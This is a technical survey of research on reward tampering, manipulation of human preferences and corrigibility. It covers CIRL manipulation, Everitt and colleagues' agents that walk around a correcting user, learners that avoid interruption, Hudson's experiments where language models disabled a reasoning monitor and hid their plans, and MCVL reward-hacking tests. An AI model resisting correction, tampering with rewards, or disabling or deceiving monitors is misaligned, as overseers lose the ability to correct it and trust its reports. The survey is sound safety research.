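An agent can manipulate a person while formally learning only a fixed fact about her. In *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, Armstrong imagines a machine that can start by tricking, drugging or otherwise manipulating a human. She then pursues one goal if the machine has manipulated her and another if it has not. The machine could conclude that she always had a single compound goal, to pursue the first if manipulated and the second if not. She had this compound goal before the machine acted, so learning it counts as ordinary updating.

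Suppose the machine could achieve 10 on the goal she would have after manipulation and 6 on her original goal. To maximise the compound goal, it would then manipulate her. Armstrong objects that the compound goal misdescribes what she wants, because she knows and cares about her original goal, and that in practice the machine is choosing her goal for her. The result also depends on scale, since multiplying one of the two goals by a positive constant leaves her behaviour unchanged but can reverse the machine's choice. Designers could try to scale the goals so that neither is more attractive, but they would first have to recognise that the goal is compound.

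The standard CIRL game excludes this particular compound goal because its reward depends only on the current state and actions. One commenter suggested that the game might be too simple to represent manipulation. Another accepted Armstrong's criticism but thought the failings minor, since a machine can hardly be expected to work out what people want if they are irrational or don't know what they want. Armstrong considers the problem fundamental. His example shows that being uninfluenceable protects people only if the fixed fact describes their wishes before the machine interferes. Deciding what counts as interference takes a judgement that is not part of the mathematics.

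### When people's preferences change

People sometimes want a machine to change their preferences, and may use a tutor or a therapy program for that reason. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models a person whose reward function can change over time, partly because of what the machine does. In one example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but if the machine shows them to him, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants to see more. The first exposure counts as −100 by his original preferences, and each later one counts as 100 by his new ones. A machine that maximises the sum of his satisfaction at each moment will therefore convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead.

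Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose judgement should count.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Favours changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in views the person would have outgrown |
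| Natural shifts | The one the person would have had at each moment without the machine | Cannot improve on that development, and may still change the person |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the machine must not alter how preferences develop | May allow little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's at each moment, with no thought for later ones | Limits the machine's abilities and still allows quick influence |
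| Privileged reward | One that the designers consider correct | Designers have to know which one that is |
| Unambiguous desirability | All of them: none may rate the policy below inaction | May allow only inaction |

The final-reward objective, which corresponds to "whatever the human says at the end", favours converting Bob even if the machine plans only one step ahead, because only the converted Bob's opinion counts. With real-time reward, shorter planning reduces the incentive to change the person, since the machine has less time to gain from the change. But clickbait earns reward immediately and loses the user's trust later, so a short-sighted machine will choose it while a longer-sighted one may not. Carroll and colleagues also prove that, for a simple class of irreversible changes, a machine maximising real-time reward will always influence the person if the change raises the long-run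 average reward and the machine plans far enough ahead.

Natural shifts are closest to the counterfactual fix. They remove the benefit of changing the standard, but they do not stop the machine from changing the person as a side effect. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one would not make him happy. Without encouragement, he would keep the ambition but never pursue it. A machine that serves the preferences he would naturally have had will push him to become a poet, and he will hate it. By his new standard he loses 10 at every step, but the machine ignores that standard because he would not otherwise have acquired it.

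Requiring unambiguous desirability would protect Derek and Bob, and would let a tutor change a student if every version of the student approved. However, a single dissenting version blocks a change. In Bob's case, the only policy that meets the requirement is to do nothing. A student's initial resentment of a difficult course could prevent the machine from offering it, even if nearly every later version of the student would be grateful.

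It may be impossible to identify legitimate influence from the rewards alone. Carroll and colleagues show that the same numbers in Bob's example also fit a story in which the influence seems desirable. For example, the conspiracy theories could be replaced by lessons that he dreads at first and later enjoys. Any rule that uses only the numbers must treat both stories the same way, so designers need some further standard, such as whether the machine deceived Bob or whether he agreed to be taught. Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is one definitive standard, but they are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without one. That gives less reason for optimism about a machine that is much better than people at changing minds.

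## Judging changes by the current reward function

The counterfactual method protects an agent's goal by tying it to a world in which nobody switched the agent on. A simpler approach gives the agent an ordinary reward function, stored as a program that people can update and that a capable agent might be able to rewrite. The agent uses its current reward function to score the predicted results of every plan, including plans that would replace that function. Everitt and colleagues, in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, trace this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 design for programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. They doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process would stop a sufficiently capable agent, so they look for designs that give it no reason to tamper.

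Under current-reward optimisation, an agent judges changes by its current reward function, so it has no reason to rewrite that function for a higher score. It may also have a reason to stop people from correcting the function, depending on how it predicts its own later behaviour.

### Causal influence diagrams

Everitt and colleagues base their argument on causal influence diagrams, which consist of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Square nodes stand for the agent's decisions, diamond nodes for the rewards or utilities it maximises, and round nodes for everything else. A solid arrow from X to Y means X can directly affect Y, while a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. An instrumental goal is one the agent pursues only as a means to reward. The agent can have an instrumental goal to influence something only if that thing lies on a path from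 a decision to a utility.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, make this precise for a single decision. They take an agent that acts optimally and ask what would happen if a different decision d could affect the result only through X, with everything else left as it was. The agent has an incentive to control X if, for some d and every optimal policy,

E[U(X_d) | observations] ≠ E[U | observations],

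where U is the utility and X_d is the value that X would have had under decision d. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if it contains a path from the decision through X to the utility. If there is no such path, either the decision cannot change X or X cannot change the utility, so the two sides are equal. If there is one, it is always possible to choose rules for the variables that create the incentive.

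A diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but cannot establish one, because an arrow from X to Y only means that Y may depend on X. For example, if the reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state, the agent gains nothing by tampering. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) shows that intention has the same graphical criterion. Neither result covers side effects, because an agent can change things that don't affect its reward.

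*Agent Incentives* illustrates the method with a program that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the program may have an incentive to manipulate those opinions. The designers could instead reward the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions. Changing the user's opinions would then no longer affect the reward, provided that the model correctly predicts what the user would have clicked with their original opinions.

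### Why a standard agent rewrites its reward function

The running example of Everitt and colleagues is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. People want diamonds in the goal area and no rocks. The observed reward at step t is

R_t = D_t · (diamonds in the goal area) + K_t · (rocks in the goal area),

where D_t and K_t are each 1 or −1. These two numbers make up the reward function, and each has a tile on the grid. When the agent stands on one of these tiles, the sign of the corresponding number flips. The function starts out wrong, with D = −1 and K = 1, so it rewards rocks. If the agent passes over another tile, where the user stands, the user corrects the numbers to D = 1 and K = −1.

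Suppose the grid contains one diamond, two rocks and a goal area with room for all three. A standard agent flips D to 1, avoids the user, and brings all three objects into the goal area. It observes a reward of 3 per step, compared with 2 for the rocks alone under the original function and 1 for the diamond alone under the corrected one, but the true reward is 1 − 2 = −1. In the diagram, a path runs from the agent's first action through the next reward function to the next reward, so tampering can be an instrumental goal.

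Whether this counts as tampering depends on what the designers intended. Under the grid's rules, the number tiles work like any other part of the world. Everitt and colleagues call stepping on them tampering because they interpret the numbers as a reward function. They also count walking around the user as tampering, since the designers expected the agent to receive the correction.

### Scoring the future with the present function

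Let S_t be the state at step t and Θ_t the reward function at that step. A standard agent choosing an action at step k maximises the expected value of

R(S_{k+1}; Θ_{k+1}) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ_{k+2}) + …,

while a current-reward agent maximises the expected value of

R(S_{k+1}; Θ_k) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ_k) + ….

In their 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter explain that the first agent simulates the evaluations it will receive, while the current-reward agent simulates outcomes and evaluates them with its current reward function. Both agents can predict that flipping D and bringing in all three objects would produce an observed reward of 3. But the current-reward agent scores that outcome with D = −1 and K = 1, which gives 2 − 1 = 1. Bringing in only the rocks scores 2, so the agent has no reason to flip D. It also can't change Θ_k, which was already in place when it chose its action.

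The method requires an agent that can predict states separately from rewards. Everitt and Hutter point out that there seems to be no way to separate the two in a model-free agent, which learns how much reward to expect from an action without building an explicit model of the world. They leave open how to build a model-free version of the method.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, distinguished three kinds of agent. A "hedonistic" agent judges the future by the utility function it will have then. "Realistic" and "ignorant" agents both use their present utility function, but only the realistic agent considers how a change in that function would affect its later actions. Everitt and colleagues later renamed realistic agents "TI-considering" and ignorant agents "TI-ignoring". TI stands for time-inconsistency, an agent's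 tendency to reverse its earlier choices when its goal changes.

### Which agent accepts the correction

The user stands in the agent's way, and walking around takes longer. Suppose the objects are in place for 20 steps if the agent takes the direct route and 18 if it takes the detour. The agent's current reward function gives two rocks a score of 2 per step and one diamond a score of −1. A TI-considering agent predicts that, after it passes the user, its reward function will favour the diamond and lead it to fetch one. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it would keep fetching rocks.

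| Route | Value calculated by the TI-considering agent | Value calculated by the TI-ignoring agent |
|---|---|---|
| Through the user | 20 · (−1) = −20 | 20 · 2 = 40 |
| Around the user | 18 · 2 = 36 | 18 · 2 = 36 |

The TI-considering agent walks around the user and gathers rocks. It would even rather stand still for the whole episode, which is worth 0, than accept the correction. The TI-ignoring agent takes the direct route because it is shorter. The user then corrects its reward function, after which the agent scores its plans with the corrected function and fetches the diamond. Once everything is in place, the three agents receive the following rewards per step.

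| Agent | Objects in the goal area | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | One diamond, two rocks | 3 | −1 |
| TI-considering | Two rocks | 2 | −2 |
| TI-ignoring | One diamond | 1 | 1 |

The TI-considering agent does worse than the agent that rewrote its reward function. It didn't tamper with its own reward function, but that function was wrong, and the agent kept it from being corrected.

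Hibbard similarly proved that an agent will not change its utility function if it modifies itself only when the change is a strict improvement by its present standards. However, planning for later changes does not protect the reward function of an agent that maximises whatever reward it receives. Everitt and Hutter note that this agent will preserve its aim of receiving reward but can still rewrite the function that produces that reward.

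### What the two variants assume

Everitt and colleagues claim that a TI-considering agent has no reason to influence its reward function except to preserve it. This claim needs three assumptions:

- The reward function is private, so it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If another robot could read D and K and helped only agents that valued diamonds, the agent might change its function to get help.
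- The reward function gives no information about how the world works. Otherwise, an agent might change its function because the user's reaction would reveal something useful.
- The reward depends on the state and not on the reward function in force at the time. A function that gave extra reward whenever D and K were both 1 would encourage the agent to set them that way.

The TI-ignoring agent needs only the first and third assumptions. It has no instrumental goal to influence the reward function, so it neither resists nor seeks correction. In the grid, it receives the correction only because the user stands on the shortest route. If the user stood one tile to the side, the agent would walk past and gather rocks. If the D tile lay on the shortest route, the agent would step on it and flip the number, even though it has no motive to tamper.

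### The price of ignoring later changes

A TI-ignoring agent does not prepare for a change of goal, even one it could easily predict. Suppose the user is certain to correct its reward function in ten steps, and bringing in the two rocks takes that long. The agent brings them in, then has to push them out again to make room for the diamond. Some of its earlier work may be impossible to undo. The agent can push objects but not pull them, so a diamond it pushed into a corner while fetching rocks will stay there.

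The same indifference leaves a TI-ignoring agent open to interference from others, because it does not distinguish a hacker's changes from the user's corrections. A TI-considering agent has a reason to guard against both. Everitt and Hutter add that a TI-ignoring agent will not try to improve itself, because it does not consider that better software or hardware would help it later. As with Armstrong's indifferent agent, correcting it would not correct any helpers it had built.

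A TI-considering agent resists being made TI-ignoring, but a TI-ignoring agent does not resist the reverse change. Accidentally making an agent TI-considering could therefore be much harder to undo than the opposite mistake.

Everitt and colleagues say the choice depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it. If designers are unsure that the function is right, being able to correct it matters more, but they then need another way to prevent unauthorised changes.

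### Learning algorithms that ignore interruptions

Some common learning algorithms may already resemble one variant or the other. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study agents whose chosen actions someone can override. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates the value of taking action a in state s as

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[max Q(s′, a′)],

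where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the next action a′. The formula assumes that the agent will take the best next action even if a supervisor is likely to stop it. One version of another algorithm, Sarsa, uses the action that actually takes place.

Suppose a short corridor gives a reward of 10, but a supervisor stops the agent there half the time, and it then gets nothing. A detour avoids the supervisor and gives a reward of 8. Q-learning values the corridor at 10 and takes it, while this version of Sarsa values it at 5 and takes the detour. Evolution strategies, which compare whole policies by their total reward, can also favour a policy that avoids interruption by looking harmless to the supervisor.

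Langlois and Everitt show that whether an algorithm learns about its own policy (on-policy) or the best one (off-policy) does not reliably predict whether it ignores overrides, although Everitt and Hutter had suggested that it does. A version of Sarsa that samples the next action from the agent's own policy is on-policy but ignores overrides, as Q-learning does. Langlois and Everitt also show that algorithms that ignore overrides do not learn to avoid damaging themselves.

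These results cover changes to actions, not to the reward function. Q-learning still learns from the rewards it receives, so it can learn to step on the D tile if doing so increases them. Like a TI-ignoring agent, it ignores some later changes, but that does not make it a current-reward agent.

### Accepting corrections from a chosen channel

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, objects that earlier work on safe interruption has to leave the agent and the shutdown signal out of its description of the world. Hudson instead changes the agent's goal so that the agent accepts updates through channels the designers have chosen. The method first lets the agent refuse any such update without penalty. It then rewards each action as if the agent had refused, and adds a small bonus δ if the agent accepts.

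In the rocks-and-diamonds example, going through the user and refusing the correction would be worth 40 by the agent's original goal. Going around would be worth 36, and going through and accepting would be worth −20. With δ = 1, the new rewards are:

| Route | Refuses updates | Accepts updates |
|---|---|---|
| Through the user | 40 | 41 |
| Around the user | 36 | 37 |

The agent therefore takes the direct route and accepts the correction. At each step it maximises only this immediate reward, so it gains nothing by preserving its goal for later. It can still take the future into account because the figure of 40 already includes the route's long-run value. The agent receives the reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so the action cannot alter the reward.

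The method works only if avoidance has at least a small disadvantage for the agent. If walking around the user took no longer, the two routes would tie and the agent might take either. The agent also has to predict what would happen if it refused an update, and a learned prediction can be wrong.

Hudson tested the method in a grid where the agent had to pass a tile that sometimes sent a shutdown signal. The agent was meant to accept signals from the chosen channel and disable those from another. Agents with the transformed goal usually did this, but agents with standard training, extra reward for updates, or a hard-coded rule to accept updates almost never did.

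In a further experiment, Hudson gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting faulty tests. He told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it found them planning to do this. When the models knew they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 per cent of the time. With the transformed goal in the prompt, they disabled it 1 per cent of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 16–17 per cent to 0.1 per cent. However, they still exploited the tests about 92 per cent of the time. They were now willing to accept shutdown but kept pursuing the same faulty goal, so people still had to notice the problem and act on it.

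Those results came from instructions in a prompt. Hudson expects training to instil the behaviour more robustly but did not test this. An extended version of the method also penalises creating other agents that resist correction, but it assumes that designers already know which actions create such agents. Whoever controls the chosen channel controls the agent's goal, and Hudson acknowledges that they could use it for their own ends.

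### Planning ahead without resisting updates

An agent that treats the user's updates as evidence about an unknown true reward function, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, can plan for corrections without having an incentive to prevent them. In the grid, Everitt and colleagues expect such an agent to visit the user as soon as possible, provided it knows that the user is trustworthy, to learn whether diamonds or rocks are valuable before it starts moving them. An agent that uses counterfactual reward learning can also anticipate corrections in this way.

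But this agent can disregard an update that it considers uninformative. This is useful if the update is mistaken, but Carey's examples show that it can have very bad results if the agent's model of the user is wrong. Everitt and colleagues warn that the agent cannot learn this model from data alone, because it never observes the true reward. Wanting information can also lead the agent to behave badly, for example by forcefully interrogating the user.

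They suggest combining the two designs. The agent would learn about the true reward function and plan for what it might learn, but it would ignore the possibility of someone changing the learning process. If learning went wrong, the user could replace the process with one that always returned the current reward function. The agent would have no reason to prevent this change, which would make it an ordinary TI-ignoring agent.

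A learning agent has to judge each future by what it would have learned by then, as Dewey's agent does. According to Everitt and colleagues, if programmers instead score every future plan with the best estimate of the reward function so far, they produce a TI-ignoring agent by mistake.

### When a correct reward function receives false inputs

Scoring plans with the current reward function does not prevent an agent from feeding the function false input. In a second grid, the agent and its reward function share a camera that shows only four tiles. The reward function correctly counts the diamonds that the camera shows in the goal area. The agent can stick a picture of a diamond over part of the lens by stepping on one special tile, or a picture of a rock by stepping on another.

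The agent can cover all four visible tiles with pictures of diamonds and then go to the goal area. The reward function counts four diamonds, even if none are there. If the grid has one real diamond, fetching it earns only 1 per step. A current-reward agent predicts the four pictures and scores them with its present reward function, which also gives 4. It therefore covers the tiles with pictures, because keeping the function unchanged does not correct the function's input.

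Covering a camera that the agent shares with the reward function deprives the agent of information, as the delusion box does, but this may not deter an agent that needs only reward. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can give that camera a false view without obscuring its own.

A reward function that takes the whole history of actions and observations as input can do better, because it can give no reward for the pictures if the agent has stepped on the special tile. Everitt and colleagues point out that if some fixed policy reliably completes the task, a suitable history-based reward function must exist, since it could reward the agent for following that policy exactly. In their grid, it would give reward only if the agent went one step up, one step right, and then stopped. This proves that a solution exists but is of little practical use, because anyone who already knew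 the right policy could program it directly.

### Rewards based on beliefs

A more practical option is Hibbard's proposal to compute utility from a model of the world. As the agent acts, its predictive model summarises the history in a belief state, such as a probability for each possible arrangement of the diamonds. Everitt and colleagues feed this belief state to the reward function instead of the camera image. If the agent covers the camera with four pictures, its belief state takes that action into account and represents the goal area as empty, so the reward is 0. The agent gets a reward of 1 for bringing in the real diamond.

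Their combined design uses both this and current-reward optimisation. When the agent chooses an action at step k, it scores a later step t by

R(B_t; Θ_k),

where B_t is the belief that its present predictive model would form from the history up to step t. Under the TI-ignoring version, the agent also assumes that its present policy will choose the later actions. It cannot improve its score by planning to replace the reward function, or by planning to damage its predictive model so that it will later mistake the pictures for diamonds. Neither replacement enters the calculation.

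The reward function has to interpret the belief state correctly. Suppose a predictive model represents a 90 per cent probability that the diamond is in the goal area as (0.9, 0.1), and the reward function uses the first number as the reward. After retraining, the model might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). The reward would fall from 0.9 to 0.1 although neither the world nor the agent's confidence had changed, and the function would now reward the agent for keeping the diamond out of the goal area.

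A TI-considering agent may therefore resist changes to its predictive model, including useful training, though it could accept a change if the reward function were updated to match. A TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to influence the model, but ordinary training can still change how the model represents beliefs. Designers would have to check after each change that the reward function still evaluated those beliefs correctly. Even with an unchanged model, the agent might find belief states that the function evaluates incorrectly, much as a classifier can mislabel an unusual image.

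The beliefs also have to contain the relevant facts. In the grid, trying to add a fifth picture removes all the pictures and restores the camera's view. Keeping track of the real diamonds therefore helps a model trained to predict observations, because the agent may see them again. If the pictures could never come off and the real diamonds affected nothing else the agent could observe, the model could predict every future image perfectly without representing where the diamonds were. A reward function that used the model's beliefs would then lack that information.

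Designers can reduce this problem by giving reward only when the belief state clearly shows that the task is complete, which encourages the agent to gather evidence. This works only if such evidence is available. Rewards based on beliefs do not help when every observation supports the wrong conclusion, as in the corrupt state where the machine misread the human's action.

### Where the guarantee can fail

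The argument against tampering depends on the accuracy of the diagram behind it. *Agent Incentives* acknowledges that the causal relationships must be known and that relationships that change over time are hard to represent in a diagram. A missing arrow can hide an incentive. For example, a diagram that treats the reward function as private would be wrong if the agent's helpers could read the function and used it to decide whether to cooperate. Diagrams also do not show how strong an incentive is, so designers cannot use them to judge whether a slight violation of an assumption matters.

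Everitt and Hutter describe another way their model differs from a real machine. The theoretical agent can only choose among policies that use its original actions and observations, but a practical system might find or create other channels and use them to feed false observations into the original ones. Everitt and Hutter cite an automatic search for a radio controller design that found a solution outside the range its designers had in mind. They leave open how to keep a practical agent within its original channels.

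The proof applies to an agent that actually maximises the stated objective. Everitt and colleagues set aside the possibility that training produces a system with a different goal. For instance, a network might learn to seek a high number on its reward register even though its training algorithm scored plans with the current reward function. The diagram of the intended objective would not rule out tampering by that network. Everitt and colleagues left practical algorithms and tests to later work, and an implementation followed in 2026.

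Even if all these conditions hold, the reward function must still be a good one, and Everitt and colleagues say explicitly that their designs do not solve the problem of specifying one. A TI-considering agent whose reward function mistakenly rewards rocks will protect that function from correction, and a more capable agent will have more ways to do so. A TI-ignoring agent lets the user correct the mistake, but it will keep filling the goal area with rocks until someone discovers the mistake.

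## Experiments with an agent that vets its own learning

The theory of current-reward optimisation does not explain how to build the idea into an ordinary learning algorithm. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) builds it in by treating each new experience as a possible change to the agent. When a reward is surprising, the agent predicts how it would behave after learning from it. If its present estimates rate that behaviour as worse, it discards the experience. In seven simulated tasks, this agent did about as well as one trained on the true reward. But it needed clean initial data, and in one task it also needed a model of the world that false observations could not distort.

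### How the agent checks an experience

The Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL) method extends algorithms, such as Q-learning, that store their experiences and train on them repeatedly. An experience consists of a state, an action, the observed reward and the next state. An ordinary learner treats a false reward like any other, so it raises its estimate of the value of the action that led to the reward and shifts its behaviour towards earning that reward again.

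MCVL uses two learned estimates. A reward model R̂(s, a) predicts the immediate reward for an action, and a value function Q(s, a) predicts the discounted total from then on. The agent first trains both on a set of experiences that contains no reward hacking. It then handles each new experience as follows:

1. It compares the observed reward with the reward model's prediction. If the two nearly agree, it stores the experience without a further check.
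2. Otherwise it makes two copies of its networks and trains them for the same number of steps. One copy trains on the stored experiences plus the new one, and the other on the stored experiences alone.
3. It simulates how each copy would behave from the same starting states, and scores both with its present reward model and value function.
4. It stores the new experience if the copy that learned from it scores at least as high as the other. If not, it discards the experience and restarts the task.
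5. In either case it carries out an ordinary training step on its stored experiences, which also updates the reward model and value function.

The score for n simulated steps is

R̂(s₀, a₀) + γ R̂(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹ R̂(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿ Q(sₙ, aₙ),

where the last term estimates everything that happens after the simulation ends.

In Box Moving, a small grid that Opryshko and colleagues designed, the agent steps on arrows to move a box, and its task is to move the box up. A faulty tile at the bottom gives a reward of 5, but an agent that keeps triggering it also keeps moving the box down. The copy that trains on this reward learns to use the tile. The reward model has not yet learned about the tile's reward, so it scores the copy only for moving the box the wrong way, and the agent discards the experience.

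In another version of the grid, the agent can collect the bonus of 5 and still move the box up, so the copy that learns from the bonus still does the task. Its score therefore does not fall, and the agent keeps the experience. A simpler rule that discarded every surprising reward performed worse in the original grid because it also discarded useful information.

Like the TI-considering agent, MCVL can resist correction. If designers repaired a faulty reward function, the new rewards would differ from the agent's predictions, and the check might stop it from learning from them. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a badly calibrated evaluator can entrench bad preferences. But the check controls only what the agent learns. The underlying algorithm still chooses the actions, so the check gives the agent no reason to walk around a user who is about to correct it.

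### Seven tasks with false rewards

Opryshko and colleagues tested the method in four grids and three simulated robot tasks.

| Task | Source of the false reward | Clean data for the first stage of training |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | A faulty tile rewards the agent while it moves the box the wrong way | A version without the faulty tile |
| Absent Supervisor | The shortest path crosses a forbidden tile, and the agent escapes the full penalty when no supervisor is present | A version where the supervisor is always present |
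| Tomato Watering | A bucket makes every tile look like a watered tomato | A version without the bucket |
| Rocks and Diamonds | A switch raises the observed reward for a rock from −1 to 10 | A version without the switch |
| Reacher (a robot arm) | Keeping the arm in one small region for 15 steps gives a reward of 50 | Random movements |
| Ant (a four-legged robot) | Hard impacts at high speed trigger a large bonus, imitating a faulty motion sensor | Random movements |
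| HalfCheetah (a running robot) | Running fast with a lowered front triggers a bonus, imitating a different sensor fault | Random movements |

Some of these tasks involve wireheading and others only reward hacking. The switch in Rocks and Diamonds changes the reward function, and the bucket falsifies the reward function's input. An agent that uses the shortcut in Absent Supervisor, however, does not interfere with the measurement.

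The experimenters compared MCVL with three other agents: the same learning algorithm without the check, an "oracle" trained on the true reward, and a frozen policy that stopped learning after the first stage. They trained each agent 10 times with different random seeds. The unchecked learners exploited the false rewards, while MCVL's final true performance was comparable to the oracle's in all seven tasks. In HalfCheetah its average was slightly lower, but within the margin of error. The frozen policy did much worse than MCVL in the robot tasks, so MCVL did not avoid the false rewards simply by ceasing to learn.

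A more common defence penalises an agent for departing from a trusted policy. The penalty must be strong enough to make hacking unattractive but weak enough to permit real improvements. Opryshko and colleagues calculated whether any such penalty existed for each grid, using the frozen policy as the trusted one. They found none in any of the 10 runs of Rocks and Diamonds. In Box Moving, one existed in 0 to 60 per cent of runs, depending on how they constructed the policies and measured the departure. They did not train agents with these penalties, but the calculation shows that distance from a mediocre policy is a poor guide, because the best honest policy may be as far from it as the hack is.

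Each check takes a lot of computation. In Ant, it requires 20,000 training updates and 200,000 simulated steps. Because the agent checks only surprising rewards, total training time rose by a factor of only 1.8 in Reacher, 3.0 in Ant and 4.2 in HalfCheetah.

### How much the check contributes

MCVL depends heavily on its clean data. In Box Moving, it did no better than the unchecked learner when Opryshko and colleagues left out the first stage of training. With 100 steps of clean training, some runs avoided hacking, and with 300 steps all of them did, even though most had not yet learned the best policy for the clean version. The agent therefore needs some idea of the task to recognise this hack, but a rough one is enough. The clean data serves much the same purpose as the known safe states in the theory of corrupt rewards.

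A second experiment tested whether the clean data alone was enough. The experimenters froze the reward model after the first stage and trained the agent on its predictions, without checking any experiences. This simpler agent matched the oracle in five of the seven tasks. But in Absent Supervisor its true performance collapsed, and nine of its ten runs did worse than the oracle's worst run. It also failed in Tomato Watering, but the comparison with MCVL is unfair there because MCVL had an accurate model of the world and the simpler agent did not.

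Most of the protection in these tasks could therefore come from a good reward model that is never trained on the false rewards. The clearest evidence that the check itself helps comes from one small grid. Results in Ant also hint that it helps. The simpler agent matched the oracle on average there, but in one run it found errors in the frozen reward model, and its predicted return rose far above anything achievable while its true performance collapsed. Opryshko and colleagues expect the check to matter more in tasks where a small set of clean data cannot capture the true reward.

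The agent must look far enough ahead. A version that compared the agent before and after a single training step did not reliably prevent hacking, because one step hardly changes the policy. By the time the policy does change, the reward model and value function already favour the hack. Replacing a suspicious reward with a penalty worked less well than discarding the experience. The stored penalties kept the copies from learning the hack, so the agent could no longer predict where the experience would lead.

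The check was less reliable when the test environment looked different from the clean one. Increasing the number of supervisors in Absent Supervisor from 1 to 10 changed only the agent's observations, but it made the networks' reward predictions much less accurate and detection less consistent. Removing two walls also made detection less reliable. In preliminary experiments, short simulations sometimes favoured a hacking policy that stayed still over a non-hacking one that first had to cross several low-reward states, but longer simulations fixed this.

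### What the guarantee covers

Opryshko and colleagues prove a guarantee for agents whose scores are accurate to within ε, meaning that no score differs from the policy's true return by more than ε. Let J⁺ be the true return of the copy that learned from the new experience and J⁰ that of the other copy. In the worst case, the agent overestimates J⁺ by ε and underestimates J⁰ by ε. It is therefore certain to reject the experience if

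J⁺ < J⁰ − 2ε.

By the same argument, it never rejects an experience that would raise the true return by more than 2ε. Between these limits, it may wrongly accept or wrongly reject an experience.

If the simulation uses an accurate model of the world and enough runs, the error is at most

ε ≤ [(1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ)] · ε_R + γⁿ · ε_Q,

where ε_R is the largest error in the reward model and ε_Q the largest error in the value function. Take a discount factor of 0.99, simulations of 100 steps, a reward error of 0.01 and a value error of 5. Since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.366, the threshold is

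2 · (63.4 · 0.01 + 0.366 · 5) ≈ 4.9.

The check is sure to reject an experience only if it would reduce the true return by more than 4.9. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100, so the agent could accept an experience that reduces its return by almost 5 per cent of that maximum. Simulating 500 steps would lower the threshold to about 2.1, because the score would then depend much less on the inaccurate value function.

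The guarantee applies to each experience separately, so it does not limit the total loss from many accepted experiences. It also does not cover experiences that the agent stores without checking. In practice, the errors in the two scores may partly cancel, because the agent scores both copies with the same networks and from the same starting states.

The assumption about the reward model is harder to satisfy than a value of 0.01 suggests. ε_R is the largest error over all states and actions, including those where the observed reward is false. If the reward model has learned to predict a bonus of 5 for something whose true reward is 0, then ε_R is at least 5 and the threshold exceeds 600, so the guarantee excludes nothing. The guarantee protects an agent that already evaluates hacking correctly, so its usefulness depends on whether clean data can teach the agent to do that.

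### When the world model is deceived

In Tomato Watering, the agent has to water tomatoes that dry out at random. A bucket makes every tile look like a watered tomato, so it works as a delusion box. MCVL avoided the bucket only when the experimenters supplied a model that tracked the real tomatoes.

Suppose there are 10 tomatoes, and an honest policy keeps 7 watered on average. An agent that stays at the bucket keeps only 1 watered but sees all 10 as watered. The reward model, trained on clean data, correctly gives 1 for each watered tomato, but the score still depends on which future the agent simulates.

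| Model used in the simulation | Score per step for honest watering | Score per step for staying at the bucket |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the agent's false observations | 7 | 10 |
| Tracks the real tomatoes | 7 | 1 |

With the first model, the check favours learning to use the bucket even though the reward model is correct. Opryshko and colleagues compare the second model to a person in virtual reality who still knows where they are physically. But the agent did not acquire this knowledge in the experiment. A model trained only to predict images might never acquire it, and rewards based on beliefs face the same difficulty.

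Nearly all the main experiments gave the agent an advantage of this kind, because they used the true rules of the environment for the simulations. The experimenters replaced these rules with a learned model only in Box Moving, training it on 50 episodes of random behaviour. The agent again avoided hacking and matched the oracle. The model did not have to be exact, since the check requires only that the honest policy score higher than the hacking one. It is still an open question whether an agent could learn a good enough model in a more complicated environment, and a harder one how it could do so without being deceived.

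### Hacks that the agent already values

The check also fails if the first stage of training teaches the agent to value the hack. Opryshko and colleagues use the CoastRunners boat race as an example. A reward model that had learned to value the boosts on the course would rate the endless loop highly. The agent would have no reason to reject experiences that lead to the loop, and the rewards from those experiences might not be surprising enough to trigger a check.

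The same could happen with the clean data in the experiments. In Absent Supervisor, the agent learned that the forbidden tile was always bad because the supervisor was always present in the clean data. Had the data included unsupervised crossings, the reward model could have learned that they were harmless. In the robot tasks, random movements provided clean data only because they were very unlikely to trigger the bonuses. Designers who collect data from a working system may not know whether the data already contains successful hacks.

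Opryshko and colleagues suggest human demonstrations, simpler tasks or filtered recordings as other sources. Each requires judging which examples are good. MCVL can preserve that judgement while the agent learns new skills, but it cannot detect errors in it.

### Rewards that an agent can satisfy

A different approach limits how much an agent can gain from its reward signal. In a homeostatic design, the agent has needs that grow over time and earns reward for reducing them, so it has little more to gain once they are satisfied. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether such agents would then return to their task rather than keep tampering, and found that those with an easy way to satisfy themselves usually failed to learn the task.

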